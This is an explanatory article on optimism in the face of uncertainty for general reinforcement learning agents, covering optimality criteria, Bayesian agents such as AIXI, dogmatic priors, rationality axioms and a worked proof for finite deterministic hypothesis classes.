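# Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for General Reinforcement Learning Agents

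## What is an optimistic agent, and in what setting does it act?

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for acting in an unknown environment. An optimistic agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and acts as if the one that allows the most reward were true, until the evidence rules it out. Statisticians first used the idea to choose among treatments or slot machines whose outcomes were unknown. It later became a standard technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

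Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a small world in which the agent sees everything that matters, returns to the same situations repeatedly, and can recover from its mistakes. General reinforcement learning makes none of these assumptions. Mathematicians can still prove results about optimistic agents in this setting, but how much they can prove depends heavily on which hypotheses the agent starts with, and even a strong guarantee does not rule out disaster.

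### Actions, histories and values

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for some goal.

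The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives the next observation and reward if it is deterministic, or their probabilities if it is random. Deterministic environments are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. One wrong prediction refutes a deterministic hypothesis about the environment, but an unlikely observation only makes a random hypothesis less credible.

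The agent wants reward over the whole future, and an infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to below 1, which multiplies each later reward once more. If the history so far is h, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is

V(π, ν, h) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow h when π chooses the actions and ν responds, and E is the expectation over whatever is random in ν. In a deterministic environment there is nothing to average, and the value is just the discounted sum. The best value attainable from h, written V*(ν, h), is the largest value that any policy has there.

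With γ = 0.9, a policy that receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the maximum value is 1/(1−γ). This quantity is also the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Rewards beyond the next ℓ steps add at most γ^ℓ/(1−γ) to the value, so an agent with γ = 0.9 that ignored everything after fifty steps would misjudge a policy's value by at most about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 10. Leike and others multiply the value by 1−γ so that it always lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does rescale errors. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 on the first scale is 0.05 on the second, so error bounds are comparable only when they use the same scale.

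The more an agent values distant rewards, the more computation it needs for planning. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a discount factor of γ = 0.99999 gives an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, and that simulating that far ahead at every step is infeasible in practice. The theory mostly ignores this problem and focuses on how well an agent could learn if it could find the best policy for any hypothesis it considers.

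### What the general setting drops

The simplest problem in reinforcement learning is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with fixed but unknown payoff probabilities that the agent's actions don't change. In the more general Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and the current action. Observations are then called states, because the latest one contains everything relevant about the past. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only incomplete or noisy information about the state, so it needs a memory.

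In general reinforcement learning, the next observation and reward can depend on the entire history in any way. One can treat each whole history as a state, but a history grows at every step, so no state ever occurs twice. The agent therefore cannot learn as it could in a small Markov decision process, by trying an action in the same state a hundred times and counting what follows. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) had to give up such counting for this reason in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm tests each hypothesis by comparing the reward that hypothesis predicted over a stretch of time with the reward the agent received.

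The general setting also does not assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Many theorems about Markov decision processes assume ergodicity, which means that from any state the agent will reach any other in finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. An environment where a robot can drive off a cliff and never get back is not ergodic.

A few assumptions remain. The sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite, which together with discounting ensures that a best policy exists. The agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Most theorems also assume that the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class, the set of environments that the agent considers possible. This last assumption is strong if the class is a list of five hypotheses, but Leike considers it rather weak if the class contains all computable environments.

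### The optimistic rule

The best-known agent for this setting is Bayesian. It gives each environment ν in a countable class a positive prior weight w(ν) and forms the weighted average ξ = Σ w(ν)·ν. This Bayes mixture assigns probabilities to observations and rewards, so it is itself an environment, and the agent can follow the policy with the highest value in ξ. After each step, the weights shift by Bayes' rule towards the environments that predicted well. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in the early 2000s, does this for the class of all computable environments, including random ones. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides gives the weight of ν as 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI can stop exploring too early and settle for a mediocre policy, which is part of the case for optimism.

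The optimistic agent replaces the average by a maximum. After a history h, with M(h) the set of hypotheses it still holds, it follows

π° = argmax over π of [ max over ν in M(h) of V(π, ν, h) ]

The formula rates each policy π by its highest value under any hypothesis in M(h), and the argmax picks the policy with the highest rating, π°. This is equivalent to choosing the pair of policy and hypothesis with the highest value. The hypothesis in that pair is the optimistic hypothesis. The agent takes the action that π° prescribes, observes what happens, updates M(h), and applies the rule again.

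The formula doesn't use prior weights, so every hypothesis in M(h) counts equally, however implausible. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives a pessimistic agent, which rates each policy by its worst case.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a machine has two buttons. The agent knows that the left button gives a reward of 0.5 on every press. It has two hypotheses about the right button. Either the button never gives a reward, or it gives nothing on the first two presses and 1 on every press after that. Under the first hypothesis, the best policy is to press left forever, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under the second, the best policy is to press right forever, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The optimistic agent therefore presses right. The first two presses give nothing under either hypothesis, but the third shows which one is true. If it gives 1, the agent keeps pressing right. If it gives 0,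 the agent presses left from then on, having received no reward for three steps.

### Where the rule came from

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to draw samples one at a time from several populations with unknown parameters, such as treatments or manufacturing processes, to maximize the expected total. This is the bandit problem, and each population is called an arm. Performance is usually measured by regret, the expected amount by which the agent's total falls short of what it would have got by pulling the best arm every time. Lai and Robbins proved that under mild conditions even the best rules have regret that grows logarithmically with the number of pulls, and they gave examples of rules that achieve this rate.

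Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, later gave a class of simple rules based on upper confidence bounds. For each arm, the agent computes the highest average payoff reasonably compatible with the data, and it pulls the arm with the highest such bound. An arm's bound can be high because its observed payoffs are high or because the agent has hardly tried it. In the second case, a few pulls lower the bound if the arm is poor. This is the simplest form of optimism, with confidence intervals taking the place of the hypothesis class.

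Researchers extended optimism to Markov decision processes around the turn of the century. R-MAX assumes that any action it has tried too few times in a given state leads to the maximum reward. MBIE (model-based interval estimation) considers all Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities lie within confidence intervals and plans for the most favorable one. UCRL does something similar for undiscounted average reward. For several algorithms in this family, the number of serious mistakes provably grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

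All of this relied on recurring states. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, dropped that requirement and defined optimistic agents for any finite class of environments, with no Markov or ergodicity assumption. They proved that such an agent eventually acts optimally in the deterministic case, and extended a weaker form of the result to random environments and certain infinite classes. The 2015 article combines this work with several related papers and adds axioms of rationality and better bounds for structured classes.

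### What counts as success

There are three main ways to make "the agent learns to act well" precise. All of them start from the same quantity. Let μ be the true environment and hₜ the history that the agent has produced by step t. The gap at step t is

V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)

the difference between the best value attainable from that history and the value of the agent's own policy π.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two long-run guarantees. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap converges to 0 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps converges to 0 in every environment of the class as n grows. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough. In random environments, the convergence must hold with probability 1 or another stated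 probability, depending on the theorem.

Neither guarantee puts any limit on how long the agent may take. For that one counts mistakes. An ε-error is a time step at which the gap is larger than ε. The sample complexity of a policy, for an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, is the smallest number Λ such that

P(the number of ε-errors is greater than Λ) < δ in every environment of the class.

Such a bound is also called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. With high probability, the agent is within ε of the best at all but Λ steps. The bound does not specify when the mistakes occur, and they need not come at the beginning.

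The two-button machine shows how these notions differ. Suppose the right button is in fact a dud, and the class consists of many such machines that differ only in a number N (1, 2, 3 and so on), which a screen shows after the first press. Pressing left forever is best on all of them. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, four habits compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Strongly optimal? | Weakly optimal? | Number of ε-errors |
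|---|---|---|---|
| Presses right three times, then left forever | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Presses right N times, then left forever | Yes | Yes | N, so no bound covers all machines |
| Presses right at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, otherwise left | No | Yes | Infinite |
| Presses right at every tenth step, otherwise left | No | No | Infinite |

The first agent is the optimist described above. Its gaps at the first three steps are 1.355, 0.95 and 0.5, and 0 after that. The second agent also eventually gets everything right on each machine, but there is always another machine on which it takes longer, so its sample complexity is infinite. The third agent never stops exploring. Its gap jumps back to at least 0.5 at every step whose number is a power of two, but these steps become rare quickly enough that its average gap goes to 0. The fourth agent's average gap converges to 0.5.

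A step can be an ε-error even if the agent chooses the correct action at that step. The gap depends on the policy's whole future, so pressing the right-hand button six steps from now lowers the present value by 0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.27, which is enough to make the present step an ε-error.

A bound at a single ε also does not imply convergence. Suppose we add a button that pays 0.49 and an agent presses it forever. The agent loses 0.01 per step, which makes a constant value gap of 0.1. It therefore never commits an ε-error at ε = 0.25, but it is not asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense.

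All three guarantees use a gap that compares the agent with the best policy from hₜ, the history the agent itself has brought about, not with what it could have achieved from the start. If the machine had an off switch that ended all reward for good, an agent that pressed it at step 1 would make an ε-error there, with a gap of 5. From step 2 on, every policy would be worth 0, so the gap would be 0 forever. The agent would therefore be strongly asymptotically optimal and have a sample complexity of 1, which is better than the optimist's 3. Lattimore and Hutter note that their definitions count an agent as optimal after it has entered an inescapable "hell", and they think the problem is probably unavoidable when environments may contain traps.

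Regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning, so the agent with the off switch would fall further behind at every step. But an agent that doesn't know which button is the off switch can't be guaranteed low regret. Proofs of low regret therefore rely on some form of the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Two parts of an agent

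In the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter describe every agent they study as a combination of two functions. The hypothesis-generating function G takes the history h and returns a finite set of environments, each updated to reflect that history. The decision function f takes this set and returns an action, so the agent's action after h is f(G(h)). The decision function depends on the history only through the set it receives.

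The optimistic rule is one choice of f. Sunehag and Hutter use it throughout and vary G according to what the designer can assume about the world. If the true environment is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class, G returns the environments in that class that are consistent with the history. If the environments are stochastic, the history may never contradict any of them outright, so G drops those that assigned it a much lower probability than the best remaining candidate did. If the list of candidates is infinite, G has to add new ones over time. MBIE also fits this scheme, with G returning the Markov decision processes inside the confidence intervals.

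G may also return a single environment. This leaves only one environment to maximize over, so the optimistic rule becomes ordinary maximization of expected value. If that environment is a Bayes mixture, the agent is a Bayesian agent such as AIXI. An intermediate case is an agent that has several Bayes mixtures with different priors and acts on whichever is currently the most favorable. G never removes any of these mixtures if each one dominates the true environment, meaning that it gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of its true probability.

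Sunehag and Hutter use axioms of rational choice to restrict the decision function f, and design G to get the guarantees. Some agents with good guarantees have decision functions that violate the axioms. For example, MERL (maximum exploration reinforcement learning), an algorithm by Lattimore and colleagues, has phases in which it follows whichever policy its remaining hypotheses disagree about most, even if they all predict little reward for it. Sunehag and Hutter regard this as irrational because they see no point in finding out whether an option is bad or very bad. They combine MERL's method for excluding hypotheses with the optimistic decision function.

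## Why act on the most favorable hypothesis rather than on an average?

A Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, so it may expect an experiment to lose more reward than it gains. It then never collects the evidence that could change that estimate. An optimistic agent with the same hypotheses runs the experiment if even one of them predicts enough reward to justify it. When that hypothesis is false, the optimistic agent gives up reward without getting the predicted return.

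### A walk along a line

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with six states in a row. The agent starts at the left end and moves one state left or right at each step, staying where it is if it tries to move past either end. The reward is 0 in the first state and −1 in each of the next four. In the last state, it is +1 in a good environment (ν₂) and −1 in a bad one (ν₁), and the agent can only find out which environment it is in by going there. Adding 1 to each reward and halving the result puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing which policy is best. In one clause, Sunehag and Hutter give the +1 to ν₁, but their figure and the rest of the example only make sense if ν₂ is the good environment.

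Suppose each move pays the reward of the state it leads to. In the good environment, walking to the right end and staying there is worth

−1 − γ − γ² − γ³ + γ⁴/(1−γ)

which is about +3.1 for γ = 0.9. In the bad environment, the agent arrives, sees that the last state pays −1 as well, and walks back. That makes nine steps at −1, worth −(1−γ⁹)/(1−γ), or about −6.1. Staying at the start is worth 0 in both environments.

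The optimist compares 3.1 with 0 and sets off. An averager that weights the two environments equally expects (3.1 − 6.1)/2 = −1.5 from the walk, so it stays. Staying looks the same in both environments, so the weights never change and the averager stays forever. To set off, it would have to be about 66% sure it was in the good environment. A prior that favors simple environments won't give it that confidence, because the good environment is no simpler than the bad one.

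The optimist goes if γ⁴ > ½, which means γ is above about 0.84. The averager goes if 2γ⁴ + γ⁹ > 2, which means γ is above about 0.93. Between these two values, only the optimist goes.

In the bad environment, the optimist gives up about six units of value and learns that it should have stayed at home. If the odds are in fact even and γ = 0.9 accurately describes how much later rewards matter, the averager's choice is better by 1.5 units on average.

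One argument for the optimist is that it is guaranteed to stop making mistakes eventually, whichever environment is real. In the bad environment, it makes an ε-error at ε = 1 on each of its five steps to the right, and none after that. In the good environment, it makes none. The averager makes no mistakes in the bad environment, but in the good one it stays 3.1 below the best attainable value forever.

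Designers often choose a γ that makes an agent plan over a much shorter period than they care about, because planning further ahead takes too much computation. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an agent that will play 1,000 games of Pac-Man but plans only to the end of the current one. Such an agent has little reason to try anything whose benefits come in later games. On the line, suppose the designer wants the highest undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. The walk then brings 992 in the good environment and −9 in the bad one, so at even odds it is worth taking. An averager that plans with γ = 0.9 still refuses it. The optimist takes it, as the designer would want, because optimism here compensates for short-sighted planning.

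A designer could also get the averaging agent to walk by changing its prior. For example, the designer could add a third environment in which the last state gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, a weight of 2.5% on this environment is enough to make the average positive, even if the environment is made up. Sunehag and Hutter use this trick to show that a Bayesian agent can explore well if its prior is optimistic. But the designer then has to know in advance which made-up environment to add.

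### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

The line example has only two hypotheses and a crude prior, but Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI, which considers every computable environment, does no better. If a hypothesis class contains all computable environments, including random ones, no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in that class, even in the weak sense, whatever prior weights it uses.

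Leike gives a short proof, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It uses an environment μ with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of ½ every time. The exploratory action starts an excursion with a reward of 0 at every step. An excursion that starts at step t lasts long enough that the rewards after it make up at most 1/t of the total value. With γ = 0.9, an excursion takes 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 66 if it starts at step 1,000.

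Suppose a Bayesian agent in μ went on such excursions infinitely often. At the start of a late excursion, its policy is worth at most 1/t, which is close to 0. A Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so the agent must also expect almost nothing at that point. But its weight on μ is still at least the starting value w(μ), because μ is deterministic and has never made a wrong prediction. In μ, the safe action is worth ½ forever, so the agent can expect at least w(μ)/2 from playing safe. This bound stays fixed while the expected value of late excursions shrinks towards 0, so an agent that maximizes expected value would eventually not start another excursion. This contradicts the supposition, so there must be a step t₀ after which the agent never explores again.

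A different environment behaves exactly like μ until t₀, after which the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. Up to t₀ the agent sees the same history as in μ, so it stops exploring at the same time and never discovers the change. From t₀ on, it collects ½ at every step when it could have had 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The proof needs a class rich enough to contain, for any t₀, an environment that changes just after t₀. Bayesian agents do well in some smaller classes. Leike cites Hutter's result that they are strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided that the effective horizon keeps growing. With a fixed γ the horizon doesn't grow, and a bad prior can trap the agent even in these environments. Orseau's theorem refutes the idea that a Bayesian agent with a broad enough prior will automatically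 explore as much as it needs to. It doesn't show that optimism works where averaging fails, because the optimistic rule has its own problems over the class of all computable environments.

### Priors that experience cannot correct

Orseau's agent explores for a while, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed priors under which AIXI may not explore at all. A universal prior gives every computable environment some positive weight, and the weights depend on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine) used to measure program length. If the agent only has to predict a computable sequence of bits, the choice of language hardly matters, because changing it changes the bound on the number of errors by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

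The main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, however silly. The LessWrong page *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* uses an agent that only outputs "I am stupid". The construction then takes an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives hell a weight of about 99% and ξ about 1%.

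With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating from the silly policy is worth at most about 0.01, because there is a 99% chance that it brings nothing. Obeying is worth whatever ξ predicts for the policy, in both environments. As long as that is more than 0.01, obeying is the only optimal action. Hell and ξ give the same probability to everything an obedient agent can observe, so the weights stay at 99 to 1 however much it observes. The agent therefore keeps obeying unless the value of obeying falls to about 0.01.

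This prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. Leike and Hutter show that it can keep AIXI on any slot machine that pays something on average, or in any loop of a Markov decision process with some expected reward. It can also make AIXI follow a policy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, which is worse than random guessing.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that count rewards over only a fixed number of steps, m. In effect, the prior assumes that a string of m random bits scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The agent's actions then have no effect on what happens during those m steps, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

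Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind dogmatic priors are unnatural, so one can object that nobody would choose such a prior. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. Allowing only languages into which a short program can translate an ordinary language doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, because with a threshold of 0.01 the translation takes only 7 bits. The result shows that giving every hypothesis some weight is not enough to make an agent's behavior independent of its prior. I would not read it as a prediction that real Bayesian agents will be dogmatic.

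An optimist that held ξ and hell as two separate hypotheses would ignore the threat of hell. The expected reward is never higher under hell than under ξ, so the optimist would act on ξ and abandon the silly policy as soon as another policy had a higher expected reward under ξ. If hell were real, the optimist would then end up there.

### From bets to probabilities

The standard objection to optimism comes from decision theory, where the usual axioms of rational choice imply that an agent maximizes expected value under a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of this result themselves. In their setup, an agent is about to observe one of m possible outcomes, and someone offers it a bet. A bet is a list of m numbers, which give the agent's gain or loss for each outcome. The 2015 article states the axioms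 as follows:

- The agent accepts or rejects every possible bet, or is willing to do either.
- It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the other side of that bet, in which all gains and losses change sign.
- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiples of them.
- It accepts any bet that is certain to make a profit, and does not reject it.

An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it had a probability for each outcome. It accepts bets with a positive expected gain and rejects bets with a negative one. (Bets with an expected gain of exactly 0 can go either way.)

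A coin toss shows how the bets an agent accepts determine its probabilities. Each bet is a point in the plane, with the gain on heads on one axis and the gain on tails on the other. The acceptable bets form a wedge with its tip at the origin, since the agent can add and scale them. The rejectable bets form the mirror image of this wedge. If the wedge covered less than half the plane, some bets would be neither acceptable nor rejectable. If it covered more than half, sums of acceptable bets would reach every point in the plane, including certain losses. So the wedge covers exactly half the plane, and its boundary is a straight line through the origin whose slope gives the probability. For example, if the line passes through the bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails, the agent treats that bet as fair, so its probability of heads is 0.6. With more outcomes, a plane or its higher-dimensional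 equivalent replaces the line.

Sunehag and Hutter allow optimism by weakening the symmetry between the two sides of a bet. An agent that rejects one side must still accept the other, but it may now accept both. The rule about sums and multiples applies to rejected bets instead of accepted ones, and the agent must reject any certain loss.

In the coin example, the rejected bets now form the wedge, and it can be narrower than half the plane. It then has two edges, and each edge corresponds to a different probability of heads, say 0.3 and 0.7. A bet falls inside the wedge only if it has a negative expected gain at both probabilities. The agent therefore accepts a bet as soon as one of its probabilities makes the expected gain positive. In general, the weaker axioms lead to a set of probability distributions where the strict ones lead to a single distribution. (Exchanging the roles of accepting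 and rejecting gives a pessimist.)

In reinforcement learning, choosing a policy for the next T steps is like choosing a bet whose outcomes are the possible histories and whose payoffs are the discounted rewards in them. Under the strict axioms, the agent picks the policy with the highest value in one environment ξ, as AIXI does. Under the weaker axioms, it may compare values across a set of environments and pick the policy with the highest value in any of them, which is the optimistic rule.

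The weaker axioms permit this rule but don't require it. An agent that picks one distribution from the set and always maximizes expected value under it also satisfies them. The axioms don't limit the size of the set either. If the set contains every possible distribution, an optimistic agent will pay 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, because one of those distributions makes heads certain. The axioms can show that optimism is coherent in a certain sense, but whether it is sensible depends on which hypotheses are in the set.

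### Buying a certain loss

A well-known argument for the strict axioms is that agents who violate them can lose money for certain. Suppose an optimist thinks the chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays 1 on heads and another that pays 1 on tails, at 0.6 each. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the heads ticket is worth 0.1 more than its price, so the optimist buys it. If the chance of heads is 0.3, the same is true of the tails ticket, so the optimist buys that too. It has paid 1.2 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1, so it loses 0.2 however the coin lands. An averager would buy at most one of the tickets, because heads and tails cannot both have a probability above 0.6.

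Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent making decisions in sequence doesn't accept several bets at once, so combinations of bets need not hurt it. This holds if the agent takes into account what it already owns. Once the optimist has the heads ticket, it values its position at up to 0.7. Adding the tails ticket would guarantee a payout of 1 but cost another 0.6, leaving 0.4, so it declines. An agent that rates whole policies from the current history, as the optimistic rule does, would make this comparison. An optimist would accept the certain loss only if it judged each ticket in isolation.

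An optimist that takes one bet at a time can still lose on average. If the coin is fair and the bookmaker offers a single heads ticket on each toss, the optimist loses 0.1 per toss on average until it has enough data to rule out chances of heads above 0.6.

Their other reply is that an agent may learn an outcome only if it accepts the bet, and that what it learns early can increase its later earnings. This is a good defense for slot machines and the six-state line, where the agent has to act to find out anything, but a poor one for the coin, which the agent could watch without betting. The optimistic rule buys the ticket anyway, because it favors options with uncertain payoffs and its formula doesn't measure how much the agent would learn from trying them.

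### Averager, optimist and explorer

Some agents, such as MERL, go further than the optimist and seek out uncertainty for its own sake. Sunehag and Hutter compare the approaches using options for which the agent knows only an interval containing the return. Suppose the averager considers all values in an interval equally likely, and the pure explorer always takes the option with the widest interval.

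| | Choice between [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.8] | Choice when [0.2, 0.85] is also available |
|---|---|---|
| Averager | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] |
| Optimist | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.85] |
| Pure explorer | [0, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.85] |

With only two options, the pure explorer picks one whose best case is worse than the other's worst case. The optimist never does this. It makes the same choice as the explorer only when the third option is available, because that option could turn out to be the best.

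Adding phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent can still provide guarantees, as in Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter discuss. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, including random ones, a guarantee that Orseau's theorem rules out for a purely Bayesian agent. But it has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

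How long the agent can use what it learns determines whether the optimist or the averager chooses better among all three options. Suppose one try reveals the exact return of the option in [0.2, 0.85], and the option in [0.7, 0.8] returns 0.75. The try returns 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.225 less on average than the option in [0.7, 0.8] would, and has only about a 15% chance of revealing a return above 0.75. Averaged over all cases, the agent gains a little under 0.008 on each later step, so without discounting it needs about 30 more steps to make up the loss.

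## Why does optimism work with finitely many deterministic environments?

Suppose the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. A single wrong prediction permanently rules out an environment, so the list can only get shorter. The optimistic agent therefore makes a limited number of serious mistakes and acts optimally from some point on. The proof is a few lines long and shows where optimism is needed.

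### The algorithm

Sunehag and Hutter start the agent with the full list M and have it repeat four steps:

1. For every environment on the list, find the best policy from the current history and its value. Pick the policy π* and the environment ν* that together give the highest value.
2. Take the action that π* prescribes, and observe what happens.
3. Delete every environment that predicted a different observation or reward.
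4. If ν* is still on the list, go back to step 2. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The agent tests all its hypotheses at every step, including those it isn't following, so one observation can eliminate many of them. But it only tests their predictions about the actions it takes, so two hypotheses that disagree, even greatly, about an action it never takes can both remain forever.

If several pairs tie in step 1, the agent can choose any of them. In Sunehag and Hutter's first version of the algorithm, from 2012, the agent chose whichever environment came first on the list.

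### A run with three hypotheses

Take a machine with two buttons, and let γ = 0.9. The agent knows that the left button always pays 0.5. It has three hypotheses about the right button:

- **A:** It pays 0.2 on the first five presses and 1 on every press after that.
- **B:** It pays 0.8 on every press.
- **C:** It pays 0.2 on every press.

C is true, but the agent doesn't know that. Pressing left forever is worth 5 under all three hypotheses. Pressing right forever is worth 8 under B, 6.72 under A and 2 under C. The best pair is therefore B and pressing right forever, so the agent presses right.

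The agent receives 0.2, so it deletes B, which predicted 0.8, and keeps A and C, which both predicted 0.2. Under A, only four low rewards now remain before the button gives 1 forever, so pressing right is worth 7.25. This is still more than 5, so the agent keeps pressing right. On the sixth press, A predicts a reward of 1, but the agent receives 0.2 again and deletes A. Only C is left, so the agent presses left from then on.

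| Step | Hypotheses on the list | Highest predicted value | Action | Reward | Gap to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 8.00 (B) | Right | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | A, C | 7.25 (A) | Right | 0.2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | A, C | 7.83 (A) | Right | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 4 | A, C | 8.48 (A) | Right | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | A, C | 9.20 (A) | Right | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 6 | A, C | 10.00 (A) | Right | 0.2 | 0.30 |
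| 7 onwards | C | 5.00 (C) | Left | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent loses 0.3 each time it presses the right button, and the gap is the discounted sum of these losses from that step on. With ε = 0.1, the agent makes six ε-errors. If A or B had been the true environment, it would have made none, because pressing right forever is the best policy in both.

The agent waits for A's good rewards only because they are close enough. If n low rewards are still to come, pressing right under A is worth

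2 + 8 × 0.9^n

since 0.2 forever is worth 2, and the extra 0.8 per press, worth 8 in total, starts n steps later. For n = 9 this is 5.10, just above the 5 that the left button offers. For n = 10 it is 4.79. So the agent pursues a reward that is up to nine low presses away and ignores one that is ten or more away.

The agent's choice depends on how many low-reward presses remain when it chooses. If A had predicted eleven low rewards, the agent would still have spent the first of them on testing B. With ten to go, it would then have pressed left forever without finding out whether A or C was true. By the definition of the gap, this is not a mistake even if A is true, because with γ = 0.9 the wait isn't worth it. A designer who cared about the undiscounted total over the next 1,000 steps would prefer going right if A is true, since that would bring 992 and going left only 500. The guarantee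 applies to the γ that the agent uses, even if the designer has a different objective.

### Why the agent ends up acting optimally

The true environment μ never makes a wrong prediction, so the agent never deletes it. The agent can therefore delete at most |M| − 1 environments, where |M| is the number of environments on the original list. After the last deletion, the list stays the same.

Consider any history h after that point, and let (π*, ν*) be the pair the agent is following. No future observation will contradict ν*, because that would cause another deletion. So every reward the agent receives from now on is the one that ν* predicted, and the actual value of the agent's policy π° equals the predicted value. The predicted value is the highest on the list, and μ is on the list, so it is at least as high as the best value attainable in μ:

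V(π°, μ, h) = V(π*, ν*, h) ≥ V*(μ, h)

No policy can have a value in μ higher than V*(μ, h), so the two sides are equal. The gap is 0 at h and at every later step. This is more than strong asymptotic optimality, which only requires the gap to converge to 0.

The agent doesn't have to find out which environment it is in. Suppose B is true, and add an environment D that agrees with B about the right button but gives a reward of 0.1 for the left button. The agent presses right forever and never learns what the left button does. It might be following D, but that doesn't matter, because it receives the reward D predicted and no surviving hypothesis predicts more.

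Only the inequality requires optimism. An agent that followed the best policy for an arbitrary surviving hypothesis would also eventually receive what it expected, but it might expect too little. If it picked C when B was true, it would press left forever, receive 0.5 each time as predicted, and stay 3 below the best value.

An agent that averages over environments can also expect too little reward, as it did on the six-state line. If it considered only B and C here and gave B a weight below 1/11, it would never try the right button.

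The proof also depends on μ being on the list. If it isn't, the agent may delete every hypothesis, with none left to follow. If a hypothesis survives, the agent still eventually receives the value that hypothesis predicted, but the optimal value in the true environment may be much higher.

### Why a good hypothesis stays the best one

The algorithm picks (π*, ν*) because it has the highest value at that moment, and then keeps it without comparing again. The proof requires the pair to still have the highest value when the agent reaches h. Sunehag and Hutter's time-consistency lemma guarantees this as long as no observation contradicts the optimistic hypothesis ν*.

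To see why, suppose the agent picks (π*, ν*) and follows π* for k steps, and the discounted sum of its rewards over those steps is S. Suppose another surviving pair (π′, ν′) now has a higher value. Go back to the moment of choice and consider a combined policy that follows π* for k steps and π′ after that. Since ν′ has survived, it predicted exactly the same k rewards. Under ν′, the combined policy was therefore worth

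S + γ^k × (value of π′ in ν′ now)

whereas the chosen pair was worth

S + γ^k × (value of π* in ν* now).

The first quantity is larger, so the combined policy and ν′ were the better pair at the start, and the agent would have picked them.

This argument relies on the environments being deterministic, because otherwise the survivors might not have predicted the same S. It also relies on geometric discounting, in which waiting k steps multiplies the weight of every later reward by the same factor. Many other ways of discounting lack this property. For instance, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent choice, meaning that an agent using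 it never changes its plans merely because time has passed.

They also show how badly an agent can behave without it. Their example is an agent that adds up the rewards of the next two steps and ignores everything later. It can collect one reward, which grows while it waits, from 1/2 now to 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. At the first step, it plans to wait once and take the 2/3. At the second step, the 3/4 is within the two steps it counts, so it plans to wait once more. This repeats forever, and the agent never receives anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits for two steps and takes the 3/4.

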